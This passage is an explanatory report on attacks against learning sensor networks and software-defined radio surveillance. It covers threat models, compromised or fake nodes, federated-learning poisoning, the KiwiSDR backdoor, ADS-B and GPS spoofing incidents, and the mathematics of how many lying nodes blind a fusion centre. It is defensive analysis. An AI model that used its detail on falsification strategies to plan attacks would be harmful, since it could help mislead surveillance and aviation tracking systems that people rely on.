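# Security risks of distributed machine learning in sensor networks and software-defined radio surveillance

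## What is a learning sensor network, and what does an attacker want from it?

A sensor network is a set of devices, spread over an area, that measure the same thing and pool their results. Electric grids, air traffic control and battlefield surveillance use them. Each device, called a node, is a sensor with its own computer. In the most common layout, the nodes report to a fusion centre, a computer that combines their reports into one decision. A learning sensor network uses a model that a computer has fitted to past measurements, instead of a rule that an engineer wrote.

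Much of the research on nodes that send false data developed around radio. A software-defined radio (SDR) does its tuning and decoding in software, so one cheap device can monitor many kinds of signal and an operator can afford to deploy hundreds of them. That is too many to guard, and Rosas, Chen and Gündüz (2018) add in *Social learning for resilient data fusion against data falsification attacks* that low cost generally rules out tamper-proof casings and heavy cryptography. An attacker may take over some of the nodes with malware or by swapping the hardware. These compromised nodes then send whatever the attacker chooses.

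### From the antenna to a decision

When a transmitter starts up, its waves reach a node's antenna, which turns them into an electrical signal. The SDR measures that signal many times a second and stores each measurement as a pair of numbers that give the signal's amplitude and phase. Engineers call these pairs IQ samples, for "in-phase and quadrature". A Fourier transform then computes how much energy a run of samples contains at each frequency.

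The node has to choose between two hypotheses. Write y(t) for what it receives, x(t) for the transmitter's signal and w(t) for noise:

- H₀: y(t) = w(t), and nobody is transmitting.
- H₁: y(t) = x(t) + w(t), and somebody is.

The simplest method is energy detection. The node squares its N samples and adds them up, then decides for H₁ if the total reaches a threshold λ (Σ y(t)² ≥ λ) and for H₀ otherwise. Noise alone can cause a false alarm if λ is too low, while a λ that is too high leads to missed detections of weak transmitters. Energy detection measures only how much energy arrives and cannot identify its source, which helps an attacker who wants to imitate a transmitter.

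Learned models are much more accurate than energy detection. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which energy detection was right about 60% of the time and machine learning was almost always right. The neural network behind that result has only about 16,000 parameters, few enough to run on a mobile device.

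However good its detector, a single node may sit behind a hill. So the fusion centre collects a one-bit decision from each of n nodes and declares a transmitter present if at least k of them report a 1. If every node reports a 1 with probability p, independently of the others, the network declares a transmitter with probability

Q = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

If five nodes each detect a real transmitter with probability 0.8 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.2, majority voting (k = 3) detects the transmitter 94% of the time and raises a false alarm 6% of the time, improving on a single node in both respects. With k = 1, the network almost never misses a transmitter but raises a false alarm in 67% of quiet periods. With k = 5, it almost never raises a false alarm but misses the transmitter about two thirds of the time. These figures assume that each node reports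 what it measured.

Some networks have no fusion centre. Instead, each node swaps values with its neighbours and moves its own value towards theirs, repeating this until all nodes hold the same average. Each node then compares that average with a threshold.

### Training and operation

During operation, the model decides whether a transmitter is on the air. Before that, a computer trains it by adjusting its parameters until its answers fit a set of labelled examples. The obvious way to train is to send every node's recordings to one place. Federated learning, which Google developed, leaves the recordings on the nodes.

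Training runs in rounds. The server picks some nodes at random and sends them the current model. Each node trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which in the simplest version is its full set of new parameters. The server then combines the updates using an aggregation rule. The standard rule is the mean, so with m nodes in the round the new model is W = (1/m) Σ Wᵢ, where Wᵢ is the update from node i. The mean gives every update equal weight, including any sent by an attacker.

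A node can record signals all day, but someone has to label which recordings contain a transmitter, and datasets in this field run to hundreds of thousands of transmissions. Pham and colleagues reduce this work by training a first model on a small labelled set at the fusion centre. They use it to assign provisional labels to the nodes' own recordings, which each node then corrects by energy detection. The approach is sensible, but anything that reaches the antenna during training can affect the labels as well as the measurements.

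An attacker who sends false reports during operation spoils the decisions based on them, but the damage stops when the reports stop. A false update during training can stay in the shared model and spread to every node, including those the attacker never touched. *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems* (Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty, 2019), a study of military coalitions, likewise distinguishes poisoning a model during training from fooling it afterwards.

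### What nodes send, and why they do not send everything

During operation, a node may send its raw samples, a summary such as the total energy, or a single bit. During training, it may send raw data, an update, or support vectors. Support vectors are the few training examples closest to the boundary between two classes, and one family of classifiers needs to keep only these. In *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) sort the whole field by what participants share: data, models, extracted knowledge or finished results.

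Detailed sensor reports allow better decisions, but they also give an attacker more room to falsify them. Kallas's doctoral thesis, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), cites several studies in which fusing detailed values works better than fusing single bits, though it requires more traffic. A compromised node that sends one bit can only flip it, whereas one that sends an energy reading can alter the number slightly and look like an honest node with poor reception. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) describes this second kind of falsification as more flexible and stealthier.

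Keeping raw data at the node and exchanging models instead of recordings reduces radio traffic. This matters because the nodes are spread out to cover ground and sense past obstacles, their radio links have little bandwidth, and many run on batteries. Keeping the data local also helps protect privacy. Sensing data from a phone can reveal where its owner has been, and Pham and colleagues cite European data protection law as a reason not to pool it. The protection is only partial, though. Ma and colleagues warn that an adversary can sometimes approximately reconstruct the raw data from the updates that nodes share.

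Keeping the recordings on the node makes the network less secure, because nobody at the centre can check a report or an update against them.

### Three uses

Much of the theory comes from spectrum monitoring. Governments license radio bands to particular users, but Kallas cites a 2002 report by the US Federal Communications Commission that found licence holders left much of their spectrum idle. A cognitive radio is an SDR that senses its surroundings and adapts to them, so it can transmit in idle spectrum and leave when the licence holder returns. Groups of these radios pool their measurements to find idle spectrum. Because the operator of every node wants to use the channel, the attacker may be an ordinary participant who has turned greedy.

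Other monitoring networks only receive signals. *Electrosense* (2017) describes one that volunteers build from inexpensive SDR front-ends and small computers such as the Raspberry Pi, with a central backend that collects the spectrum data. Crowdsourced aircraft tracking works similarly. Aircraft broadcast their identity and position, and volunteers with SDRs send what they receive to a shared service that maps the aircraft. A false aircraft can appear on the map if a dishonest volunteer reports it, or through spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates an aircraft and honest volunteers pass on the false broadcasts.

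Attacks have more serious consequences in military and border surveillance. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes how armed forces sense the spectrum to eavesdrop, locate transmitters, and jam or resist jamming. It also covers learned models that recognise an individual transmitter by small manufacturing flaws in its hardware, even among units of the same make and model. The nodes in these settings may have to operate in a war zone or in territory the adversary controls. Tomsett and colleagues add the case of coalition partners who must learn together over poor links.

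### Four questions about the attacker

A threat model is the set of assumptions a defender makes about the attacker. Claims that a network "resists" attack mean little without one. Answering four questions provides most of a threat model.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two aims an attacker can have in spectrum sharing. A vandal reports a busy channel as free, so that the network misses the licence holder and other nodes interfere with it. An exploiter reports a free channel as busy, so that honest nodes leave and the exploiter has it alone. In surveillance, a missed detection hides a transmitter, and repeated false alarms wear out the people who must answer them. An attacker may also want to discredit the network itself, and almost any errors will do that if there are enough of them. In spectrum sharing, the interference may persuade licence holders to stop sharing at all. Pham and colleagues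 also distinguish attacks on particular channels from attacks on every channel.

An attacker's knowledge is usually limited. A compromised node has only its own noisy reading, so if it inverts a reading that was already wrong, it sends the fusion centre the right answer. Knowing the fusion rule helps a good deal. An attacker who knows that the five-node network above runs with k = 1 needs only one node to keep a channel marked as busy. Some studies assume an omniscient attacker, who sees every honest report before sending its own and can save its false reports for when they will change the decision. Rosas and colleagues consider an attacker who has mapped the network from its traffic and targets the most important nodes. Few real attackers will know this much, but a defence that works only against ignorant ones is not very useful.

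Kallas identifies three places where an attacker can alter data: the signal on its way to the node, the node itself, and the link from the node to the fusion centre. They differ in what the attacker can see. An attacker who controls only the link can change a report without knowing what the node measured, and one who controls only the signal never touches a node. During training, the attacker can corrupt the examples, their labels or the finished update. The attacker can also choose when to act. A node that constantly sends false data does the most harm at first but is soon detected, while one that does so only occasionally may go undetected for longer.

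An attacker's power depends partly on how many nodes it controls and whether they work together. The compromised share, written α, is the fraction of nodes the attacker controls, whether hijacked devices or fake ones that it enrolled. Rosas and colleagues assume that each node is compromised independently with the same probability, which makes the mathematics tractable. This assumption is optimistic in one respect, because malware can spread from node to node, and identical cheap devices may share a flaw that exposes them all at once. In federated learning, the attacker's share also varies between rounds, because only some of the nodes take part in each one. If 30% of a large pool is compromised and ten nodes are drawn at random, the attacker holds a majority in roughly one round in twenty. A defence that relies on an honest majority can therefore fail in some rounds even though most nodes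 in the pool are honest.

Collusion makes a given α more dangerous. According to Zhang and colleagues, compromised nodes that compare readings before they report can estimate the truth better, and so falsify their reports more effectively. They can also give each other high ratings where nodes rate one another's trustworthiness. Colluding requires extra communication, which in a network without a fusion centre may have to pass through other nodes and can reveal the attack.

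### Faulty nodes, compromised nodes and Byzantine generals

Honest nodes also send wrong reports. Some have a damaged antenna or a software bug, and even a healthy node errs when the signal is weak. The fusion centre cannot tell from a single wrong bit whether the node that sent it is honest or malicious. But an attacker can time its false reports for when they will matter and coordinate them across nodes, whereas faults occur regardless of what is at stake and are unrelated to each other unless they share a cause. An attacker can also hide among the honest errors by keeping its error rate close to that of an honest node with poor reception.

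The technical literature calls compromised nodes Byzantine, after a problem that Leslie Lamport and colleagues published in 1982. In it, the generals of a Byzantine army surround an enemy city and must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger and some of them may be traitors. A traitor can tell some generals that he will attack and others that he will retreat. Such conflicting messages matter most in networks where nodes communicate directly with one another. In computing generally, the term covers any arbitrary failure, malicious or not, but work on sensor networks mostly uses it for nodes under an attacker's control. These nodes are insiders with valid credentials, so checking who sent a message does not reveal whether its content is false.

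### The honest fusion centre

Nearly all of this research aims to protect the network from its own nodes and assumes the fusion centre can be trusted. Zhang and colleagues find that studies of centralised sensing always assume a reliable fusion centre. Pham and colleagues defend the assumption for cellular networks, where the fusion centre is typically well protected deep inside the operator's systems, while phones and small devices are far easier to capture. The assumption is also convenient for theory, because no rule for combining reports can help if the attacker controls the computer that makes the decision.

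Rosas and colleagues object that large networks often cannot be built that way. Cheap nodes have short-range radios, so the aggregators that collect and forward their reports have to sit nearby in the field, where an attacker can reach them. An attacker who tampers with one aggregator can block or alter the reports from every node behind it. The objection is strongest for surveillance in hostile territory and weakest for a phone company's core network.

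A fusion centre sees all the reports together and can notice the ones that do not fit. Without one, each node sees only its neighbours' reports, and a false value can spread from neighbour to neighbour before anyone has seen all the reports. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues judge decentralised sensing more vulnerable than centralised sensing.

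## How does an attacker get control of a node or of what it hears?

Kallas names three targets: the signal, the node and the link. An attacker can also enrol its own nodes or attack the fusion centre. These five entry points differ in what the attacker needs beforehand and in how many nodes a single success affects. Most of the documented cases come from hobby radio and aviation. Judging by the published accounts, the cases involved ordinary software and no learned model. They show that the entry points exist and, in several cases, that people use them, but evidence of how false data affect a learned model has to come from experiments.

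### Taking over the device

A node is a small computer on a network, and attackers get into it much as they get into any other. They may use a factory password the owner never changed, or malware that exploits a known flaw the owner never patched. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* reports on a July 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The weaknesses behind reported aviation incidents included default credentials, poor patching, insecure remote services and operating systems that no longer receive support. The audit concerned aviation systems in general, but receivers run by volunteers are unlikely to be better maintained.

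An attacker with administrator rights controls everything the node sends, during both training and operation. The attacker can alter the samples before the detector processes them, or bypass the detector and send a forged report. In federated learning, the attacker also gets a copy of the shared model and can study it for weaknesses.

Physically capturing a node gives an attacker the same control, but someone has to reach the device, so attackers usually gain one node at a time. They gain more if the captured node stores a password or key that other nodes share.

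The maker of a device often has the widest access to it. If the maker can install software remotely, so can anyone who breaks into its update server and obtains the key that marks an update as genuine. Every node that installs the attacker's update is compromised. A maker may also keep its own login for customer support, and the KiwiSDR is a well-documented example.

The KiwiSDR is a shortwave receiver that many owners open to other listeners over the internet. In July 2021 its users discovered that the developer could log in to their devices. According to Vumetric's *Software maker removes "backdoor" giving root access to radio devices* (2021), the developer said that this access had been present in all versions, for remote administration and debugging. It gave root rights, meaning full control of the operating system. The developer had already admitted to it in a forum thread in 2017, so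 it existed for at least four years. (Press reports called it a backdoor in the ordinary sense of a hidden way into a computer, which has nothing to do with the backdoors that an attacker can train into a model.)

*The KiwiSDR Backdoor Situation*, an article on a site for SDR hobbyists, accepts that the developer only wanted to use the backdoor to help customers with configuration problems, but it also describes how an outsider could have exploited the receiver. The web interface used no encryption, so the administrator's password crossed the network in readable form, and anyone who logged in with it had root rights. Ars Technica's *For years, a backdoor in popular KiwiSDR product gave root* (2021) found no indication of malicious use, though the developer had apparently entered users' devices without permission over the years. Version 1.461 of the software closed the backdoor, and neither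 article contains evidence that anyone had used it to falsify data.

### Why one flaw can compromise many nodes

Rosas and colleagues' assumption that each node is compromised independently of the others fails badly in a case like the KiwiSDR, where one secret opened every device. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose that the attacker controls each of n nodes with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between any two nodes. The compromised share α then averages p whatever the value of ρ, but its variance is

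Var(α) = p(1 − p) [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

If p = 0.05 and the nodes are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of α is 2.2 percentage points in a network of 100 nodes and 0.2 points in one of 10,000, so α in a large network is likely to be close to 5%. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is 7.2 points for 100 nodes and still 6.9 points for 10,000. Adding more nodes of the same kind therefore barely reduces the risk from a flaw they share. If ρ = 1, the attacker controls the entire network with probability 5% and no nodes with probability 95%.

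Buying nodes from several makers can make an attacker less likely to control a majority of them but more likely to control a third. Suppose an operator splits its network equally among three models with unrelated flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. Compared with using a single model, the chance that the attacker gets a majority of the nodes falls from 5% to 0.7%, but the chance that it gets at least a third rises from 5% to 14%, because there are now three flaws to find. Splitting the network therefore helps if its way of combining reports fails only when half the nodes are compromised, but hurts if it already fails at a third.

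Different hardware can also run the same software. OpenSky is a volunteer network that has collected aircraft broadcasts since 2013. The growth chart in *OpenSky Report 2018* (2018) marks the release of a feeder for the decoding program dump1090 and the addition of OpenSky support to the Radarcape receiver's firmware. A feeder is a program that sends a receiver's data to the network. Both steps make joining easier and put identical code on many nodes with different owners in different countries.

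### Enrolling fake nodes

An attacker who cannot break into existing nodes may be able to mount a Sybil attack, enrolling many fake nodes that look to the fusion centre like separate participants. The attacker only has to meet the network's requirements for joining. The fake nodes need no antennas, because the attacker can invent their measurements or copy them from a real receiver.

With h honest nodes and s fake ones, the fake share of the network is α = s/(h + s), so reaching a given α takes s = hα/(1 − α) fake nodes. Against 100 honest nodes, an attacker needs 25 fakes to make up a fifth of the network and 100 to make up half. The number of existing nodes limits an attacker who hijacks them, but an attacker who creates fake nodes can keep adding more as long as enrolment is easy. An operator can largely prevent this attack by installing every node itself and giving each one a cryptographic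 key. Volunteer networks cannot easily do so, since their coverage depends on letting strangers join. OpenSky's growth chart marks when the network added anonymous receivers.

An attacker can outnumber the honest receivers in one area even when the volunteer network as a whole is large. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) puts OpenSky at more than 7,000 registered receivers, but each covers only what is in its line of sight, typically out to 400 or 500 km. Five fake receivers would be less than 0.1% of the network but a majority in an area that only three honest receivers cover.

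Someone who owns one genuine receiver can also send false data from it, as someone seems to have done on 28 January 2026. Volunteers receive aircraft broadcasts sent over ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) and pass them on to tracking sites. Know Your Meme records how an aircraft with the call sign VANCE1, posing as Air Force One, appeared to draw a caricature of US Vice President J. D. Vance above Mar-a-Lago. In the discussion of wubin's *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance*, a commenter pointed out that the track appeared on ADS-B Exchange but was missing from several other sites. Receivers feeding those sites would have picked up a real radio broadcast, so someone probably sent the track directly to ADS-B Exchange without transmitting anything by radio.

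A second case was less of a joke and harder to explain. In *Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F*, a thread on the ADS-B Exchange forum, L10H (2024) reported that the site showed a business jet in places where it was not. On 21 August 2024 it appeared to fly from Hanover to Madrid and back, while L10H's own receiver logged it at Amsterdam. L10H suspected that someone was sending false data to hide the jet's real flights. Two later tracks followed the exact paths of an Air Canada and a Lufthansa flight, at different times and sometimes at unrealistic speeds. Copying a real flight helps an attacker because the path will look natural to any software that checks its shape.

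The false presidential aircraft over Florida seemed to come from one receiver, but L10H, a pseudonymous hobbyist, noted that four or more receivers appeared to follow it. That fits a Sybil attack. It also fits L10H's guess that someone tampered with the feeder software, which would be a correlated compromise. The evidence for either is weak because it comes from a pseudonymous hobbyist and no one in the thread established the cause. The incident does show that agreement among receivers proves little unless they are known to be independent.

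### Altering the link

To attack a link, the attacker needs a position on the path between a node and the fusion centre, such as a router or radio relay. The attacker can read messages if they are unencrypted and change them if they are unauthenticated, and can block or delay them either way. An attack near a node affects only that node's reports, but an attack at the kind of aggregator that worries Rosas and colleagues affects reports from many nodes.

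The link also carries messages to the node. In federated learning, an attacker who can alter these messages can replace the model being sent with a false one, which the node will then train and use. The KiwiSDR's password was sent unencrypted, so someone who only listened to the link could then have taken over the device.

Aviation still relies on links of this kind. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 21 September, found that the applications the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pilots and airlines use to exchange text messages are vulnerable to interception and spoofing because of limits in authentication, encryption and protocol design. In GAO's hypothetical example, an attacker transmits a false cancellation of a flight's clearance, which could delay or endanger the flight. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. According to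 AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, these include stronger authentication for the messages.

### Attacking the fusion centre

An attacker with administrator rights at the fusion centre does not need to compromise any nodes. They can set the decision directly, change the aggregation rule, or send a corrupted model to the whole network. Most research excludes this case, but an attacker with much less access can do part of the same damage by tampering with the reference data the centre relies on.

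Aircraft broadcast a numerical address, which tracking services look up in a database to identify the aircraft. Some of these databases are crowdsourced, and *Evading the Public Eye* examines malicious edits to them as a way to hide private jets from people who follow their owners' travels. After a false edit to an aircraft's entry, honest receivers still report its correct address and position, but the service attaches the wrong aircraft to those reports. Labelled examples play a similar role in networks that learn. In the scheme of Pham and colleagues, errors that an attacker plants in the fusion centre's small labelled set could spread to the provisional labels on every node.

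### Transmitting false signals to honest nodes

The last entry point requires no access to the network, only a transmitter in range of the nodes, enough power, and a signal in a format the nodes accept. Every node in range then reports the same false information even though none is compromised, so a defence that looks for outliers among the nodes detects nothing. A more skilled attacker can shape the signal specifically to mislead a learned classifier.

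The simplest way to control what a node hears is to transmit a false identity. In a February 2026 story that NDTV carried in full, Reuters reported that a large Chinese military drone had made at least 23 flights since August 2025 while broadcasting the registration codes of other aircraft. Most of the flights were over the South China Sea. Flightradar24, a commercial tracking site, usually displayed the drone as an Ilyushin-62 cargo aircraft of Rada Airlines in Belarus, and at other times as a Royal Air Force Typhoon, a North Korean airliner or a private Gulfstream. On one flight in August it used four identities in about 20 minutes. On 18 November the real Belarusian aircraft took off while the drone was using its identity, so one aircraft seemed to be in two places.

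Flightradar24's communications director doubted that this was a programming mistake, given the flight patterns and the way the codes were used. China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. The disguise was weak because the drone kept the call sign YILO4200, which analysts had already linked to the Wing Loong 2, a Chinese surveillance drone. Analysts told Reuters that the disguise was unlikely to fully deceive air traffic controllers or military radar but could waste an opponent's time in a conflict. Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing made a similar accusation in 2020, claiming that US military aircraft had used false civilian identities at least 100 times that year.

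Satellite-navigation spoofing feeds nodes false data indirectly and affects far more aircraft. GPS signals are extremely weak when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them with imitations and make a receiver calculate a false position. An aircraft at cruising altitude can be vulnerable to a transmitter as far away as the radio horizon, about 300 miles, according to Felux and colleagues. The aircraft then broadcasts the false position over ADS-B, and honest volunteers pass it on.

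Most passenger aircraft have been able to recognise spoofing and exclude GPS when calculating their position, but most ADS-B transmitters take their position from GPS alone. Pilots therefore often know where they are while their aircraft broadcasts a false position. El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS*, a BBC World Service report, describes a Royal Air Force aircraft carrying the British defence secretary over Estonia in 2026 that suddenly broadcast a position 300 km away in Russia, above a lake near St Petersburg, at a speed of 11 km/h. More than 100 passenger aircraft broadcast false positions on the same day.

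Several bodies have counted such events. *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025) gives figures from a joint report by six northern European governments. *Sweden Accuses Russia of Widespread GPS Jamming Over Baltic Sea* (The Moscow Times, 2025) gives the Swedish Transport Agency's numbers, and the BBC report uses data from SkAI Data Services, an aviation consultancy.

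| Area and period | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe, January–April 2025 | 122,600 flights; in April, 27.4% of all flights | Jamming and spoofing | Volokita |
| Swedish airspace, 2025 up to early September | 733 incidents, against 55 in 2023 | Jamming and spoofing | The Moscow Times |
| Baltic region, 2025 | 59,447 cases, against 17,243 in 2024 | Spoofing | El Mostrador |
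| Gulf, March 2026 | 5,381 flights, against 99 in February and 14 in January | Spoofing | El Mostrador |
| Worldwide, 2026 | Over 800 flights a day on average | Jamming and spoofing | El Mostrador |

Jamming only drowns out satellite signals, which leaves a gap or a warning in the data, while spoofing inserts a false position. Counts that combine the two therefore overstate how much false data reached the tracking networks. Counting methods also differ. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites just over 700 flights with suspected spoofing in Gulf air corridors by March 2026, a fraction of SkAI's figure for that month alone. The growth is steep in the Baltic and the Gulf but not uniform. Felux and colleagues counted 1,000 to 1,500 spoofed flights a day worldwide in mid-2024 and fewer than 500 after September, mainly because spoofers in the Middle East and around the Black Sea were less active.

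Hardly any of this spoofing seems to be aimed at tracking networks, but it still fills them with false positions. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) infers the targets from the false paths. In Myanmar, airliners appear to fly in circles 60 to 400 metres across. No airliner could turn that tightly, but such circles would suit an attempt to confuse small commercial drones. The larger circles in Russia suggest that the targets there are cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones.

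They also let outsiders detect the spoofing. Both research groups use fixed rules written by engineers. They look for sudden jumps in position and impossible speeds, and Felux and colleagues keep only false locations that several aircraft report. Receivers can also cross-check a claimed position by comparing when the signal reached each of them. But the researchers can only see spoofing where airliners fly and volunteers run receivers, and much of Russia has few receivers.

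GAO found that the FAA has no defined capability to detect all spectrum threats in real time, and AVweb reports that the FAA had completed no formal risk assessment for seven of the eight systems GAO reviewed. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* attributes the gap largely to budgets and says the FAA can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. In 2022, spoofing around Dallas airport confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures.

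False aircraft positions can do harm after the flight because they remain in archives that researchers use. OpenSky's archive holds over 35 trillion messages, and more than 650 publications have used it. *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories* observes that earlier work on verifying aircraft locations typically assumed such data was clean and used simulated attacks for testing. A model trained on the unfiltered archive may learn to treat spoofed tracks as normal, even though the people who ran the spoofers were trying to stop drones.

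## How many lying sensors make the network's decision worthless?

An attacker who controls a node can falsify its reports by sending the fusion centre something other than what the node measured. The damage is easiest to calculate when each node sends one bit, 1 for "signal present" and 0 for "signal absent". When a certain share of the nodes, called the blinding share, is compromised, the reports carry no information about whether a signal is present. The blinding share is one half if the attackers work independently and know only their own sensors' measurements. Attackers who know more need fewer nodes, and a small network can make many errors well below the blinding share.

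### How the fusion centre counts reports

An honest node has a detection probability, d, which is the chance that it reports a 1 when a transmitter is on the air, and a false-alarm probability, f, which is the chance that it reports a 1 when nobody is transmitting. Majority voting and the other k-out-of-n rules count the 1s, giving every node equal weight.

That wastes information if some nodes detect transmissions more reliably than others. The Chair–Varshney rule, published in 1986, weights each report by how strongly it favours one hypothesis over the other. A 1 from node i adds ln(dᵢ/fᵢ) to a running total, and a 0 adds ln((1 − dᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ)), which is negative. The fusion centre declares a transmitter present if the total exceeds ln(P(H₀)/P(H₁)), where P(H₀) and P(H₁) are the probabilities of silence and of a transmission before any reports arrive. If the nodes err independently and the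 fusion centre has the right values of d and f, no other rule makes fewer errors on average.

A node with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 moves the total by 2.2 in either direction, and one with d = 0.6 and f = 0.4 moves it by only 0.4. One good node therefore outweighs five poor ones, and an attacker who captures it gains all of that influence until the fusion centre revises its weight. As Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks*, point out, the rule reduces to majority voting when errors are symmetric, meaning that every node is equally likely to err whether or not a transmitter is on the air. (Silence and transmission must also be equally likely beforehand.)

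### The blinding share

Suppose each node is compromised with probability α, independently of the others, and the fusion centre does not know which ones are. A compromised node takes its own measurement, then turns a 1 into a 0 with probability p₁₀ and a 0 into a 1 with probability p₀₁. If an honest node reports a 1 with probability P, a node picked at random does so with probability

(1 − α)P + α[P(1 − p₁₀) + (1 − P)p₀₁] = P[1 − α(p₁₀ + p₀₁)] + αp₀₁.

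Putting d and then f in place of P, and subtracting, gives the gap between the reported detection and false-alarm rates:

gap = (d − f)[1 − α(p₁₀ + p₀₁)].

The reports are useful only because 1s are more common when a transmitter is on the air. The attack multiplies this difference in frequency by the factor in square brackets. At α = 1/(p₁₀ + p₀₁) the factor is zero, so 1s arrive equally often whether or not a transmitter is on the air, and no way of counting or weighting the reports can help. To blind the fusion centre with as few nodes as possible, an attacker flips every bit those nodes send (p₁₀ = p₀₁ = 1) and needs to control half the network. If the attacker's nodes send random bits instead (p₁₀ = p₀₁ = 0.5), the attacker needs to control every node.

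The blinding share does not depend on d, f or the number of nodes, so an operator cannot raise it by buying better sensors or more of them. Better sensors and more sensors do help a great deal below the blinding share. With 11 nodes, d = 0.9, f = 0.1 and a majority vote, the network errs about 0.03% of the time when there is no attack. If each node is compromised with probability 0.3 and compromised nodes always flip their reports, the reported d and f become 0.66 and 0.34, and the network errs about 13% of the time.

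Adding nodes can make up for this. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, measure the damage by the Chernoff information C, which describes how fast the error probability falls as a network grows. With n nodes and the best fusion rule, that probability shrinks roughly like e^(−nC). For symmetric errors, C = −ln(2√(q(1 − q))), where q is the reported detection rate. In the example, C falls from 0.51 to 0.054, so the operator needs about 9.5 times as many nodes for the same accuracy. An exact calculation agrees well, giving an error rate of about 0.05% for 101 nodes under this attack. The same formulas give the other rows below.

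| Compromised share α | Reported detection / false-alarm rate | Majority error with 11 nodes | Nodes needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.03% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.7% | 1.9× |
| 0.2 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 4% | 3.9× |
| 0.3 | 0.66 / 0.34 | 13% | 9.5× |
| 0.4 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 29% | 39× |
| 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 50% | No number is enough |

These error rates average over the number of nodes the attacker happens to control. If exactly three of the 11 nodes always flip their votes, the majority is wrong 2.9% of the time, rising to 11% with four, 32% with five and 68% with six. Once the attacker has a majority, the vote is therefore wrong more often than right. At α = 0.3, the attacker controls six or more nodes in only 8% of cases, but those cases account for more than 40% of all errors.

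Constant flipping is harder to correct than cruder attacks. If the compromised nodes in the same network always send a 1 instead, the reported rates are 0.93 and 0.37, and a majority vote errs 9% of the time when transmission and silence are equally likely. If the attack is known, the fusion centre can require eight 1s instead of six, which cuts the error to about 1%. Changing k does not help against constant flipping in this example, because flipping distorts both rates equally and so leaves the majority as the best threshold.

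### Rare signals

A surveillance network may listen to a channel that is usually silent. If a transmitter is on the air only 10% of the time, false alarms have many more chances to occur, so the fusion centre should require more evidence before it declares a transmission. With the 11 nodes above and no attack, six 1s are just enough to declare one. When each node has a 0.3 chance of being a constant flipper, the threshold should rise to eight, and the fusion centre then catches only 45% of transmissions. Once α passes about 0.44, even 11 reports of a 1 do not outweigh the initial odds, and the best rule is to declare the channel silent whatever the nodes report.

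In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) call a fusion centre blind when its best decision is no better than one based on the initial odds alone. They find that at least half the sensors must lie for this to happen. The reports do carry some information until that share is reached, but in a small network looking for a rare signal, they can stop improving the decision sooner. Adding nodes moves the point of failure back towards one half.

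Rarity can also change which false reports do most harm. The same paper considers an attacker who does not know k and tries to make each report as likely as possible to be wrong. Such an attacker should flip both 1s and 0s only if

(1 − d)/(1 − f) < P(H₀)/P(H₁) < d/f.

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the limits are 1/9 and 9. If the transmitter is on the air 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and about two thirds of the 1s that a node measures are false alarms. Flipping the 1s would correct more reports than it falsified, so the attacker does better to flip only its 0s.

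The answer is simpler for large networks, where Kailkhura and colleagues prove that constant flipping reduces the Chernoff information most when α is below one half. Above one half, an attacker can blind the fusion centre with any pair of flipping probabilities that satisfies α(p₁₀ + p₀₁) = 1. At α = 0.8, the two probabilities need only add up to 1.25, so the attacker can choose a less conspicuous combination. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* shows that these results also hold for small networks when the fusion centre knows the attacker's strategy and uses the best rule against it, but they may not hold when it does not know the strategy.

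### Attackers who know the truth

The compromised nodes described so far sometimes flip a wrong reading into a correct report. An attacker who knows whether a transmitter is on the air avoids this mistake. *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Marano, Matta and Tong, 2009) studies cooperating attackers who reprogram sensors to send fictitious observations, and assumes that these attackers know the true state. Kailkhura and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but useful as a bound.

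The assumption that attackers know when a transmitter is on is less unrealistic in surveillance than in spectrum sharing, because someone who hijacks nodes to hide their own transmitter knows exactly when it is on.

Kallas summarises the 2009 result as a blinding share of 50%, at least in very large networks. For nodes that send one bit, however, a short calculation gives a lower figure. Compromised nodes that know the truth send a 0 whenever a transmitter is on the air and a 1 whenever it is not. The reported detection rate is then (1 − α)d and the reported false-alarm rate is (1 − α)f + α. These are equal when

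α = (d − f)/(1 + d − f).

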